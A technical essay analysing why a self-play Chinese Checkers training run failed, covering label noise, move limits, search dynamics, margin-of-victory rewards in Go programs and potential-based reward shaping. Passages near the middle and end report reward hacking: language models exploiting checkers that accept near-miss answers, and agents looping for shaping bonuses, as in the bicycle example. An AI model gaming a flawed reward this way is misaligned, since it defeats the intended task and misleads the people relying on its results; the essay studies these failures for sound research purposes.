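Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of their from-scratch run to gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a network's weights after each batch of examples. They argue that the gradients for both the value and the policy "can be ambiguous" because very different final positions earned the same reward. They don't define "ambiguous". One precise definition is that a gradient is ambiguous when its average over many games, which improves the network, is small compared with the random variation around that average, which only pushes the weights back and forth.

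### What the value network learns from unreliable labels

The value part of the loss, (z − v)², has a slope of 2(v − z) with respect to the prediction v, so a label z of +1 pushes the prediction up and −1 pushes it down. Over many games that pass through the same position, these pushes cancel when v equals the average label.

Now suppose that the distance lead decides the label, and that the label matches the true winner with probability q. The true winner here means the player who would fill the far corner first if two competent players took over the game. (Early in training, the original players are no use as a standard. Two random players would need millions of moves to finish, by which time the position at the move limit would hardly matter.)

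In a position that Blue should win, Blue's distance label is +1 with probability q and −1 with probability 1 − q, so it averages q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If Blue should win only some of the time, and correct labels would average V, the distance labels average (2q − 1)V, provided that errors are equally common in all positions. With q = 0.55, that average is a tenth of the true value.

The random variation does not shrink with it. Take a position from which Blue wins 60 games in 100, so that V = 0.2. A correct label has a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and it takes 96 games before an average of 0.2 is two standard errors above zero. With q = 0.55 the average label is only 0.02, the variance is almost 1, and the same confidence takes 9,996 games. In general, the number of games grows by a factor of about 1/(2q − 1)²:

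| Share of labels that are right (q) | Signal that remains (2q − 1) | Games needed, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 100 times |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 2,500 times |
| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Training on Karki's labels, about 74% of which matched the solved result, would take a little over four times as many games by this formula. That is a modest increase, and his agent learned well.

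The same factor appears in the theory of learning from mislabeled data. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a bound on the number of labels a learner needs, and the bound grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of wrong labels, or 1 − q. Learning is still possible because random errors do not change which predictor is expected to fit the labels best, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains. If 45% of the labels are wrong, a perfect predictor disagrees with 45% of them and a coin toss disagrees with 50%, so the perfect predictor still fits better, though only slightly. These results are for yes-or-no predictions, but the averaging works the same way for a value network, which predicts a number.

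Experiments with real networks roughly agree. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding randomly labeled images to the correctly labeled ones. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels needed therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The share of dependable labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, and the square of the ratio between those shares is 21.5. *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) tests the case q = 0.55 directly, on learning how similar two data points are. With 45% of the labels wrong, accuracy still approached 100% as the number of examples grew to 200,000.

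The 2019 run had far too few games for this. If its labels were right 55% of the time, its roughly 4,300 games carried about as much information on who was winning as 43 correctly labeled games. The effects of the reward and the shortage of data multiply, though Liu and colleagues list them as separate causes.

Nobody has measured q for that run. In a sensible game, each player takes 22 or 23 turns to cover 56 rows, about 2.5 rows a turn, so the four-row lead needed for a win equals roughly a turn and a half of progress. A lead that size probably predicts the winner fairly well near the end of a race but poorly at the beginning, when a single good bridge can overturn it.

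Unreliable labels would also explain the flat loss curve. A network that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 on labels of +1 and −1. If q is 0.55, the best possible network has an error of at least 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the value part of the loss can hardly fall. The flat curve is only weak evidence of unreliable labels, though, because too little data or a badly chosen learning rate could also cause it.

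### Draws

If a share d of games end as draws because the lead is too small, the average label is multiplied by a further factor of 1 − d. If random play has scattered the twelve pieces evenly over the board, the lead has a standard deviation of about 8.6 rows, and about a third of games are draws. The share of draws was probably higher in the first real games, because the pieces start level and need time to spread out.

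These draws may still have done more good than harm, because a small lead is the least reliable sign of the true winner. Suppose half of all games end with a small lead, and the leader is the true winner in 52% of those games and 58% of the rest. If every leader is scored as the winner, the average label in a won position is 0.10. Scoring small leads as draws cuts that average to 0.08, but it also halves the variance, since half the labels are now exactly 0. The network then needs only 78 games for every 100 it would otherwise need. However, all its value estimates end up closer to zero, which matters when the tree search uses them.

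### The hidden clock

The 2019 network's input does not include the number of moves left before the game stops, although the label can depend on it. Suppose Blue is five rows ahead but has one piece stranded at the back and will lose the race. Blue's label is +1 if the game stops on the next move, but −1 if 80 moves remain, because Red then has time to overtake. If 40% of such positions occur close to the limit, the average label is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is wrong in both situations.

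Pardo and colleagues describe the result of such conflicting updates as "an inaccurate average". The average also drifts during training, because how often a position comes up near the limit depends on how the current network plays. Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the program can wait, which gives no reward, or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state has no exit and gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, but a program that isn't given the remaining time can do no better than wait forever. Labeling positions with the result of the whole game, as AlphaZero does, avoids some of the other errors that Pardo and colleagues discuss, but it doesn't fix this one.

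*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists two move counters among the chess network's inputs. One counts all moves so far, and the other counts moves since the last irreversible one, which the 50-move draw rule depends on. Liu and colleagues could have added a similar input for the moves remaining. This would have made their network's labels consistent, but the labels would have described a game with a time limit, in which a dash just before the limit is a good move. The two-stage agent also had a move limit and no such input, but this hardly mattered because sensible games finish well before move 100, whereas almost every game in the from-scratch run reached the limit.

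### Errors that more games cannot fix

Random errors average out over enough games, but some errors in a distance label are systematic. The lead in distance doesn't reflect formation, such as a bridge that is ready to use or a piece that has fallen too far behind to benefit from one. In some positions, the player who is behind on distance usually wins, so q, the probability that the label is correct, is below 0.5 and 2q − 1 is negative. If q is 0.3, the network learns a value of −0.4 for the player who should win, and more games make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

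The overall accuracy of the labels can hide this. If a tenth of positions are of this kind and q is 0.6 in the rest, 57% of all labels are right. The network will learn to judge most positions correctly but will consistently misjudge the ones where formation matters most.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model earns a reward when an automatic checker accepts its answer, but checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can learn to exploit can stop learning or make the model worse.

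One experiment used a reward similar to the distance rule. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. When the checker made moderate numbers of random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as those trained with a correct checker. In another run, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so wrong answers earned rewards almost as often as right ones, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct checker.

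A distance rule counts a near miss as a success. But the rewards never all become +1, because two players in a zero-sum game cannot both earn it. The players can keep getting better at getting ahead on distance even after this has stopped making them better at filling the corner.

Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a model whose performance collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the formula above predicts only slower learning. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems finished about nine points below one trained on correct answers. With half the answers wrong, methods designed to cope with such errors did no better than the standard method. However, the wrong answers came from the same model before training, so they were mistakes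 it was already inclined to make, which makes this an imperfect test of random error.

### From bad values to bad moves

In an AlphaZero-style program, errors in the outcome labels reach the policy only indirectly, through the value estimates that guide the search.

In the search formula, Q + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n), each visit to a move raises n and so lowers the second term. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the totals for the different moves therefore gradually even out. If Q is the same for every move, the totals are equal when 1 + n is proportional to p(a). The visit counts then reproduce the probabilities the network gave before the search.

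*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves more generally that the visit counts approximate the best compromise between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the network's own probabilities. The network's probabilities have more influence when there are fewer simulations.

The gradient of the policy loss with respect to a move's raw score (logit) is p − π, where p is the network's probability for the move and π is the move's share of the search visits. If the search returns the network's own probabilities, the gradient is zero and the policy loss does not change the network.

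The settings of the 2019 run show how little of a weak signal gets through. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, an untrained network gives each of them a probability of 1/30, and one move is better than the rest by 0.2. With c = 3.5 and 175 simulations, the totals level out at these visit counts:

| How much better the network rates the best move | Visits to the best move | Visits to each other move |
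|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct labels) | 28 | 5 |
| 0.02 (q = 0.55) | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 0 (flat values) | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The best move stands out clearly when the labels are correct, but its lead shrinks to less than one visit when they are right 55% of the time, and a real search can only make whole visits. AlphaZero's 800 simulations would help somewhat, giving the best move about 32 visits and each of the others about 26.

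Noise can easily outweigh a difference that small. Liu and colleagues mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the program would try unusual moves. The noise usually falls on a few moves. If nearly all of it falls on one move and the search values all moves about equally, that move gets about 55 of the 175 visits. The noise changes with every search and averages out over many games, but the 2019 run had few games.

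An untrained value network also adds its own errors. It rates some positions above others for no good reason, and the search treats these differences as real. Unlike the added noise, these errors stay the same from one search to the next until training changes the network.

Consistently wrong values harm training more than flat ones. If the network has learned to value a distance lead above everything else, the search concentrates on moves that gain ground, and the policy learns to play them. Later games then contain fewer backward moves and fewer carefully built bridges, so the program collects little evidence that these can win. Such a program would keep misplaying positions like Liu and colleagues' example of a race that only a backward move can win.

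### Policy gradients and the two seats

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO don't use search, so a distance-decided result affects the policy more directly. In the basic version, the update after each game is the result R minus a baseline b, multiplied by the direction that makes the moves played more likely. The baseline is an estimate of the player's expected result.

Wrong results weaken this update by the same factor as before. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this factor for language models in *Rate or Fate?*. The average update is proportional to J, which is 1 minus the share of bad answers the checker accepts minus the share of good answers it rejects. If both shares are 1 − q, J equals 2q − 1. In their theory, a model improves if J is positive, drifts in no particular direction if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the same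 turning point at J = 0.

In self-play, the same policy plays both sides of a zero-sum game, so the result averaged over the two seats (first player and second player) is always zero. Training therefore can't improve the policy by trying to raise this average. *GameSmith* instead treats each seat in turn as the learner, with the opponent's moves as a fixed part of the environment, and adds the two updates together.

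Each seat also needs its own baseline, because most games favour the first player. If the first player wins 70% of games, the expected result is +0.4 for that seat and −0.4 for the other. Using these values as baselines reduces the variance of R − b from 1 to 0.84. If the first player wins 95% of games, the variance falls to 0.19. The average update stays the same in both cases, because the baselines do not depend on the moves played.

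Seat baselines help very little when distance results are unreliable. With q = 0.55, the first player's expected result shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, and subtracting it reduces the variance by less than 0.2%. Nearly all the remaining variation comes from wrong results, which the seat does not help to predict.

A distance rule can erase the first player's advantage. When a game stops after 100 moves, each player has made 50. Two equally fast players are then tied on distance, so the game is a draw, although the first player would have won the race to the corner by one move.

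### Testing the explanation against Go

Liu and colleagues' explanation depends on the variety of final positions that earn the same reward. Go has this variety too, because the player with more points at the end wins, and boards on which Black has won can look completely different but all get the same label. AlphaZero trained on such labels, with no extra reward for the size of a win, and McGrath and colleagues describe its play in Go as superhuman.

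Real wins in Chinese Checkers also vary. Once Blue's six pieces fill the far corner, Red's six can be arranged on the other 43 slots in about 6.1 million ways. Far more arrangements count as a win on distance, roughly 29 trillion if a third of all arrangements are draws. Go has vastly more winning boards than that.

A network gets contradictory feedback only when the same position, or positions it cannot tell apart, receive different labels, so different boards can share a label without contradiction. The distance rule is easy to learn on the final board, since the network only has to add up the rows of the pieces and compare the total with a threshold. The problems arise in earlier positions and in how the label relates to winning.

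In Go, the label always identifies the winner, because the rules use the same count to decide who wins. The rules of Chinese Checkers do not use distance to decide the winner. Liu and colleagues trained the from-scratch agent to be four rows ahead when the game stopped, then tested it on a game won by filling a corner. They do not report a match under the training rule, which could have shown whether the agent failed to learn or learned the wrong game.

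Stopping games early need not ruin the training signal if the labels are reliable. In the chess training that McGrath and colleagues describe, the program could resign in 80% of its games, once its value estimate gave it an expected score of 5% or less. If those estimates are accurate and draws are rare, at least 95% of the resulting labels are right, and the program needs only about 1.2 times as many games as it would with error-free labels. The program played the other 20% of games to the end, and researchers can use these to check whether it resigns too soon.

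The variety of final positions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The more likely causes are that the labels often disagreed with the true winner, that games stopped long before the winner was clear, and that there were too few games to average out the errors. Liu and colleagues report a loss curve and a match result but did not measure gradients, so their account of ambiguous gradients is a hypothesis.

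The researchers could have used their own greedy player to estimate q, the probability that the player ahead on distance when a game is stopped would have won. The greedy player would take over both sides of each stopped game and play until someone fills a corner. The share of these games won by the player who was ahead would estimate q. The greedy player can finish thousands of games in a few minutes. The estimate would probably be somewhat too high, because greedy players rarely use the formations that let a player come from behind.

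## Rewarding the margin of victory in games that always end

The distance rule in the 2019 experiment made two changes at once, because it rewarded a lead and did not wait for a win. In games with a final score, such as Go and Othello, a designer can separate these changes by rewarding the size of a win while still playing every game to the end.

### Careless play and needless risks

In Go, players score a point for each spot on the board that they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. Silver and colleagues ignored the margin of victory when they trained AlphaZero, so a win by half a point received the same reward as a win by 50. AlphaGo had the same kind of reward, and it was known for giving away points late in games it was winning.

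Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain this carelessness with a formula for a player's chance of winning:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead in points, x is the player's bonus points, if any, and β is larger when the lead is more certain. If β is 1 and x is 0, a player one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and wasting that point cuts the chance to 50%. For a player ten points ahead, wasting a point cuts the chance from 99.995% to 99.988%.

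A value network can't reliably detect a difference that small. As with unreliable labels, the search then gets little guidance, and training does little to correct wasteful moves. This is usually harmless, but *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* notes that such moves sometimes lose a lead and change the result.

A program rewarded only for points takes needless risks. Suppose a player has a safe move that always wins by 1 point, and a risky move that wins by 20 points 60% of the time and loses by 20 points otherwise. The risky move has an average margin of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, so the program will choose it and lose four games in ten that it could have won. If the reward is instead 1 for any win and −1 for any loss, the safe move is worth 1 and the risky move is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the program will choose the safe move.

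### Go programs that use the score

Go programmers widely believed that training on points alone does not work, but there was no published evidence. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this belief on a 9-by-9 board in *Leela Zero Score*. They replaced the win-or-loss label in Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, with the final margin divided by 81, the number of intersections on the board. They stopped after 1.4 million games, when 40 rounds of training in a row had brought no improvement.

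The program learned to play sensible Go and ended up about 3,000 Elo points above random play. But it was about 1,500 points weaker than Morandin and colleagues' program SAI, which had trained on wins for a similar number of games. At that gap, it would beat SAI in about one game in 5,600. A strong amateur beat it 14–1, although the program had a clear advantage in several of those games. In balanced positions it often attacked for more points when it could have settled for a narrow win.

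The small labels may have contributed, because the search could easily miss the difference between a narrow win and a narrow loss. When every point on a 9-by-9 board has an owner, the margin before komi is odd, so Black wins with a lead of 9 and loses with a lead of 7. The labels for those two results differ by only 2/81, or about 0.025, on the scale that Pasqualini and colleagues used, compared with 2 for win-only labels.

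The 1,500 points may overstate the harm done by the reward. Pasqualini and colleagues describe a single run, and SAI's training differed in other ways. For instance, its network received extra information about the stones on the board.

SAI learns about margins from win-or-loss labels. Its network predicts α and β, and its training games use many values of komi. Some games start from a position in the middle of another game, with komi reset to make the position even. Each label records only who won under that komi, but over many games the network learns how many points ahead a player is.

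After training, SAI can aim for a bigger win by acting as if its lead were smaller than it is, which makes single points matter again. Morandin and colleagues tested this adjustment in games between equally strong networks. When SAI used it only with at least a 70% chance of winning, Black's average winning margin rose from 11.1 points to as much as 17.0. Black won 30.0% of games without the adjustment and at least 26.8% with it. When SAI used the adjustment without a threshold, its win rate against strong opponents fell quickly. Morandin and colleagues mostly avoided strong versions of the adjustment during training because these seemed to make the program worse.

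Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which combines the two rewards. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and KataGo adds

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where x is now the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The added term always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so any win is worth more than any loss. It changes fastest near the expected margin, which gives KataGo a reason to care for single points even when it is far ahead.

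In the example above, on a full 19-by-19 board with an expected margin of 1, the safe move is worth 1.00 and the risky move 0.24. KataGo would play the risky move only if it won at least about 90% of the time, while a program rewarded only for points would play it at any win rate above 52.5%.

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a strong earlier program, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The score reward may have contributed little to this. Wu added it to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap, and he does not report training a version without it.

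He did test the effect of having the network also predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Without these two extra tasks, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The tasks give the network feedback on which part of the board it misjudged, but they don't change the program's objective.

KataGo's training games also continue to the end, with less search once one side is almost certain to lose. AlphaZero resigned such games. Playing on takes slightly more compute, but it gives KataGo a real final score for every game.

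KataGo's score predictions are still in use. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) classifies a Go position as winning if KataGo predicts a lead of 7.5 to 15 points.

### Rewarding rank among recent games

Wu had to choose a curve and a weight for the score, but *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The reward for a game is 2f − 1, where f is the share of recent training games in which the same side had a worse outcome. For example, an outcome better than 80% of recent ones gets a reward of 0.6.

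The paper tests this on the opposition game, a race between two chess kings, on a board three squares wide and nine long. Quick wins rank above slow ones, and slow losses above quick ones. The network predicts the chances of a win, draw or loss and the number of moves left, and the program converts these predictions into a reward using the latest ranking. A network that predicted rewards directly would soon be out of date, because the reward for a given outcome changes as the program improves.

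Programs with a win-only reward were slow to learn to finish their games. Against a perfect opponent, they wasted moves until the game hit its limit and became a draw. The rank-based program also started slowly, because all outcomes earned the same reward until it had some games to compare. It then learned quickly, as did a program with a hand-tuned bonus for speed. However, the test used that same hand-tuned formula to score every program, so it favoured those trained to win quickly and is weak evidence that ranking helps a program win more often.

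Ranking can also encourage risky play. Suppose that a 1-point win beats 55% of recent outcomes, a 20-point win beats 95%, and a 20-point loss beats 5%. The rewards are then 0.1, 0.9 and −0.9, and the risky move comes out ahead. The paper offers an optional bonus that widens the gap between the narrowest win and the narrowest loss. If half of recent games were wins, the bonus used in its tests changes the three rewards to 0.3, 0.7 and −0.7, which makes the safe move better again:

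| Reward | Safe move | Risky move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-only | 1.00 | 0.20 | Safe |
| Points | 1 | 4 | Risky |
| KataGo's combination | 1.00 | 0.24 | Safe |
| Rank | 0.10 | 0.18 | Risky |
| Rank with a bonus for winning | 0.30 | 0.14 | Safe |

Researchers have also used rank-based rewards for single-player problems. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such work, notes that these rewards have outperformed a standard reward between 0 and 1. In *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023), the program competes directly against an earlier version of itself.

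### Graded results in nine games

Cohen-Solal (2020) made the broadest comparison in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*. He replaced the usual +1 and −1 with graded values, keeping every win above a draw and every draw above a loss. One version used the final score, in games that have one. Another rewarded quick wins more and penalized slow losses less.

Cohen-Solal trained programs for 48 hours with each reward, repeated this 48 times, and had the finished programs play each other. These are the shares of games they won:

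| Game | Plain +1 or −1 | Final score | Quick wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 49.8% | 70.6% | 50.1% |
| Amazons | 36.8% | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| Surakarta | 33.5% | 68.9% | 43.1% |
| Breakthrough | 39.0% | – | 69.5% |
| Hex | 33.3% | – | 66.1% |
| Santorini | 42.7% | – | 59.7% |
| Lines of Action | 50.9% | – | 57.1% |
| Clobber | 43.7% | – | 47.0% |
| Outer Open Gomoku | 33.0% | – | 41.4% |
| Average | 40.3% | 69.1% | 54.9% |

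Graded values clearly helped in most of these games. Breakthrough is the closest to Chinese Checkers, since players race to get a piece across the board. Its pieces only move forward, so its games always end. The programs looked only one move ahead in these matches, and the differences might be smaller with a deeper search.

The final score was the best reward in all three games that had one, whereas Pasqualini and colleagues found it weakened their Go program. The search method may explain part of this difference. AlphaZero's search averages values, so a few big wins can make up for several losses. Cohen-Solal used minimax, which values each move by the opponent's best reply. If the search reaches the reply that refutes the risky move, it values that move at −20. His program also stores proven wins separately and chooses them over any unproven position, however high its estimated score.

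The search method also accounts for much of the program's strength. *Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2020) compared the program at Hex with Polygames, an AlphaZero-style program. The minimax program learned much better over 30 days, even though two of its three networks had trained only on wins and losses.

Its successor, Athénan, had won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, a competition for game-playing programs, according to *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026). Athénan still keeps both the plain result and the graded value, and secures a certain win before trying to improve the score. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) reports that Athénan learns more than 30 times as fast as AlphaZero, but that figure compares whole systems and does not isolate the effect of the reward.

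Rewarding only a win, draw or loss also remains common in 2026. *GameSmith* uses +1, 0 and −1 for all its games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program this way at Connect Four, and 78.5% of its moves matched those of a perfect solver. The solver prefers faster wins, so some of the moves that didn't match may have been slower ways to win. Additional training on the solver's moves raised the match rate to 84.9%. They did not test a graded reward.

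### Scores before the end of a game

All these methods take the score or the number of moves from a finished game, and they never reward the winner less than the loser. A distance lead at a move limit comes from an unfinished game, and it can give the higher reward to a player who would have gone on to lose.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured how well a score predicts the winner of an unfinished game. The project stopped chess games at a move limit, then played some of them on to find the real result. It compared predictions based on material, meaning the value of the pieces each side had left, with predictions from a new tree search at the stopping point. The measure was the Brier score, a squared error for which lower is better:

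| Stage of training | Material | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.491 | 0.444 |
| Later | 0.388 | 0.193 |

Early in training, the search was only slightly better than a material count, but later it had half the error. A material count may therefore be a reasonable stopgap for a weak program but a poor choice for a stronger one.

Chinese Checkers could have a graded reward based on actual wins. When Blue wins by filling the far corner, the number of rows Red still has to cover is a natural margin of victory. A designer could add a small bonus for this margin, or for winning in fewer moves, while keeping every win worth more than every loss. But the program would receive the bonus only in games that end in a win, which are rare at the start of training.

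## Paying for distance during the game

A designer can give a reward each time a piece advances a row, instead of waiting for a win, so that even the first random games produce rewards. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best, but there is a way of calculating them that has been proven not to.

### Payments that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method, which is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every position s a score Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to a new position s′ then earns an extra payment of

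F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount.

In a race game, Blue's potential could be its distance lead, and Red's could be the negative of that lead. Without a discount (γ = 1), Blue's reward after every move, including Red's, is the change in Blue's lead. If the lead goes from 0 to 2, 1, 4 and 2, the rewards are +2, −1, +3 and −2. They add up to 2, which is the final lead minus the initial one. The intermediate leads don't affect the total because each is added once and subtracted once.

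The same cancellation happens with a discount. Over a game of N moves, the payments add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

No strategy can change the starting position s₀, so the last term does not affect which strategy is best. The potential of the final position s_N could affect which strategy is best, so the designer has to set it to zero.

Ng and colleagues proved that a single learner then has the same best strategies with and without the shaping rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a player can expect after making move a in position s and playing optimally from then on. Shaping changes this total to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every move available in s, the ranking of the moves doesn't change.

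A lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), points out that the identity holds for any strategy, so nearly optimal strategies also stay nearly optimal. It also suggests that a good potential is close to the true value of each position under best play. If Φ(s) equals that value, the shaped value of every position is zero, and the learner can recognise the best move from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew those values would not need to train a program, but a rough estimate of them, such as a distance lead, can still help.

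### The proof for games with several players

With two learners, each one's best strategy depends on what the other does. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means perfect play by both sides.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged for any number of players. Each player can have a different potential, as long as it is zero wherever the game ends. At an equilibrium, no other strategy would give a player a higher expected total from position s. This remains true after subtracting the player's potential, Φ(s), from the totals being compared, and Lu and colleagues show that the reduced totals are the player's expected totals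 in the shaped game. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, independently proved that shaping preserves the equilibria.

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that any progress reward not of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the equilibrium in at least one game. Their example has three positions, A, B and C. One player chooses whether to go from A to C directly or through B, and the other players' actions have no effect.

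Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move, with γ = 1. The detour through B earns a bonus of 2 and the direct route earns 1. If the original game gives 0.5 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the player should go straight to C. With the bonus, the direct route earns 1.5 in total and the detour earns 2, so the player takes the detour. Lu and colleagues' construction works for any bonus that favours one route over another, because the original reward can always favour the other route by half the difference. It doesn't work for potential-based bonuses, because they are the same for both routes.

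The converse still allows other rewards for distance to be harmless in some games. A designer who uses one has to check the particular game, because the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward does no harm.

### What happens to the lead at the end

Suppose Φ is the distance lead, γ = 1, and both players start level. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end and gives no reward for winning, a player who builds a lead of 20 rows collects 20 points along the way and loses them all on the last move. The total is the final potential minus the starting potential, 0 − 0 = 0. A player who shuffles one piece back and forth all game also gets zero, as does one who loses badly.

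Potential-based shaping gives every strategy the same total, so it cannot replace a reward for winning. It can only help a program find a reward that already exists. In the 2019 from-scratch run, the first few thousand games probably contained hardly any real wins. With correctly closed shaping and a win-only reward, nearly all those games would have earned a total reward of zero.

If the designer stops a game at a move limit and leaves the potential as it is, the total reward is the final lead minus the initial lead of zero. The program is then playing a race for distance, as it did under the distance-decided rule, except that a lead of 40 rows now brings a larger reward than a lead of four. Giving the reward row by row spreads it over the game, but the program is still rewarded for its final lead.

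A large enough reward for winning makes every win score higher than any stopped game. On the 49-slot board with six pieces a side, no lead can exceed 44 rows, because the pieces get in each other's way. A player who wins by filling the far corner is always at least one row ahead. If each row of the lead adds c to the score, a reward for winning of more than 43c is therefore enough. Even then, a player may accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a bigger lead, like the Go programs that took risks for points.

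Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the potential of the final state matters. In his example, a learner can move to one of two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the goals keep these potentials and the starting position has a potential of zero, the shaped returns are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The learner then picks the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

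The same problem can create new equilibria. Grześ describes a game for two cooperating players with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10. If the potential on the −10 outcome is large enough, both players heading there becomes an equilibrium.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a training game stops, including at a move limit. If Blue is seven rows ahead when the limit arrives, Blue's last reward includes −7. The same position keeps its normal potential when it comes up in the middle of another game. Leaving out the reward for the last move is not enough, because the potential of the second-to-last position would remain in the total, and a player could still gain from a big lead just before the end.

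A program that bootstraps at the move limit needs a different treatment because it adds its own estimate of the rewards still to come. In the shaped game, that estimate should be the position's true value minus its potential. Subtracting the potential cancels the lead that the player has already been rewarded for, so the designer should leave the potential in place. Early in training, however, the network has not yet learned to subtract it, so the lead still counts as a reward.

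### Shaping as a starting guess

Rewards for distance help learners that update their estimates after each move, even if the rewards always cancel by the end of the game. At the start of training, such a learner estimates the value of every position as zero, so it rates a hop that earns +2 immediately above a retreat that earns −2. It therefore moves forward long before it has learned anything about winning.

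Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several learners. Both results apply to learners whose initial estimates a designer can set directly, for instance in a table. For a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others, the equivalence is only a rough guide.

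Shaping by distance lead therefore has roughly the same effect as the greedy player in the two-stage agent. It makes pieces move forward, so more games reach a real win, and later experience can then correct the initial preference for moving forward. This fits the results in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where shaping sped up early training of a strategy-game program but the final agent became superhuman on win-or-loss rewards alone.

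An AlphaZero-style program would benefit much less from rewards for distance. It labels each position with the result of the whole game, z, so the shaped label would be z − Φ(s). The network would have to learn to subtract a distance lead it could already work out from the board, and the label would add no information about who is winning. A designer could get the benefit more directly by adding the distance lead to the network's value estimates at the start of training.

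### Loops that earn money

A progress bonus that isn't a difference in potential between positions can reward a player for going nowhere. In Klassen's example, a learner moves along a short row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal and nothing for moves away from it. Moving forward and then back earns (3 − 1) + (−1) = 1 point, and the learner can repeat this forever. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the move back loses an extra 3 points. The loop then loses 2 points, so the learner does better to reach the goal.

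Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Chinese Checkers allows the same trick, since pieces can move backward. Suppose a player gets 1 point for each row forward and loses 0.01 for each row back. A piece that hops six rows along a bridge of pieces and returns the same way earns 5.94 points. Repeating this for 40 turns earns 118.8 points, as long as the bridge stays in place. A player who goes straight home gains 56 rows and earns only 66 points, including 10 for winning.

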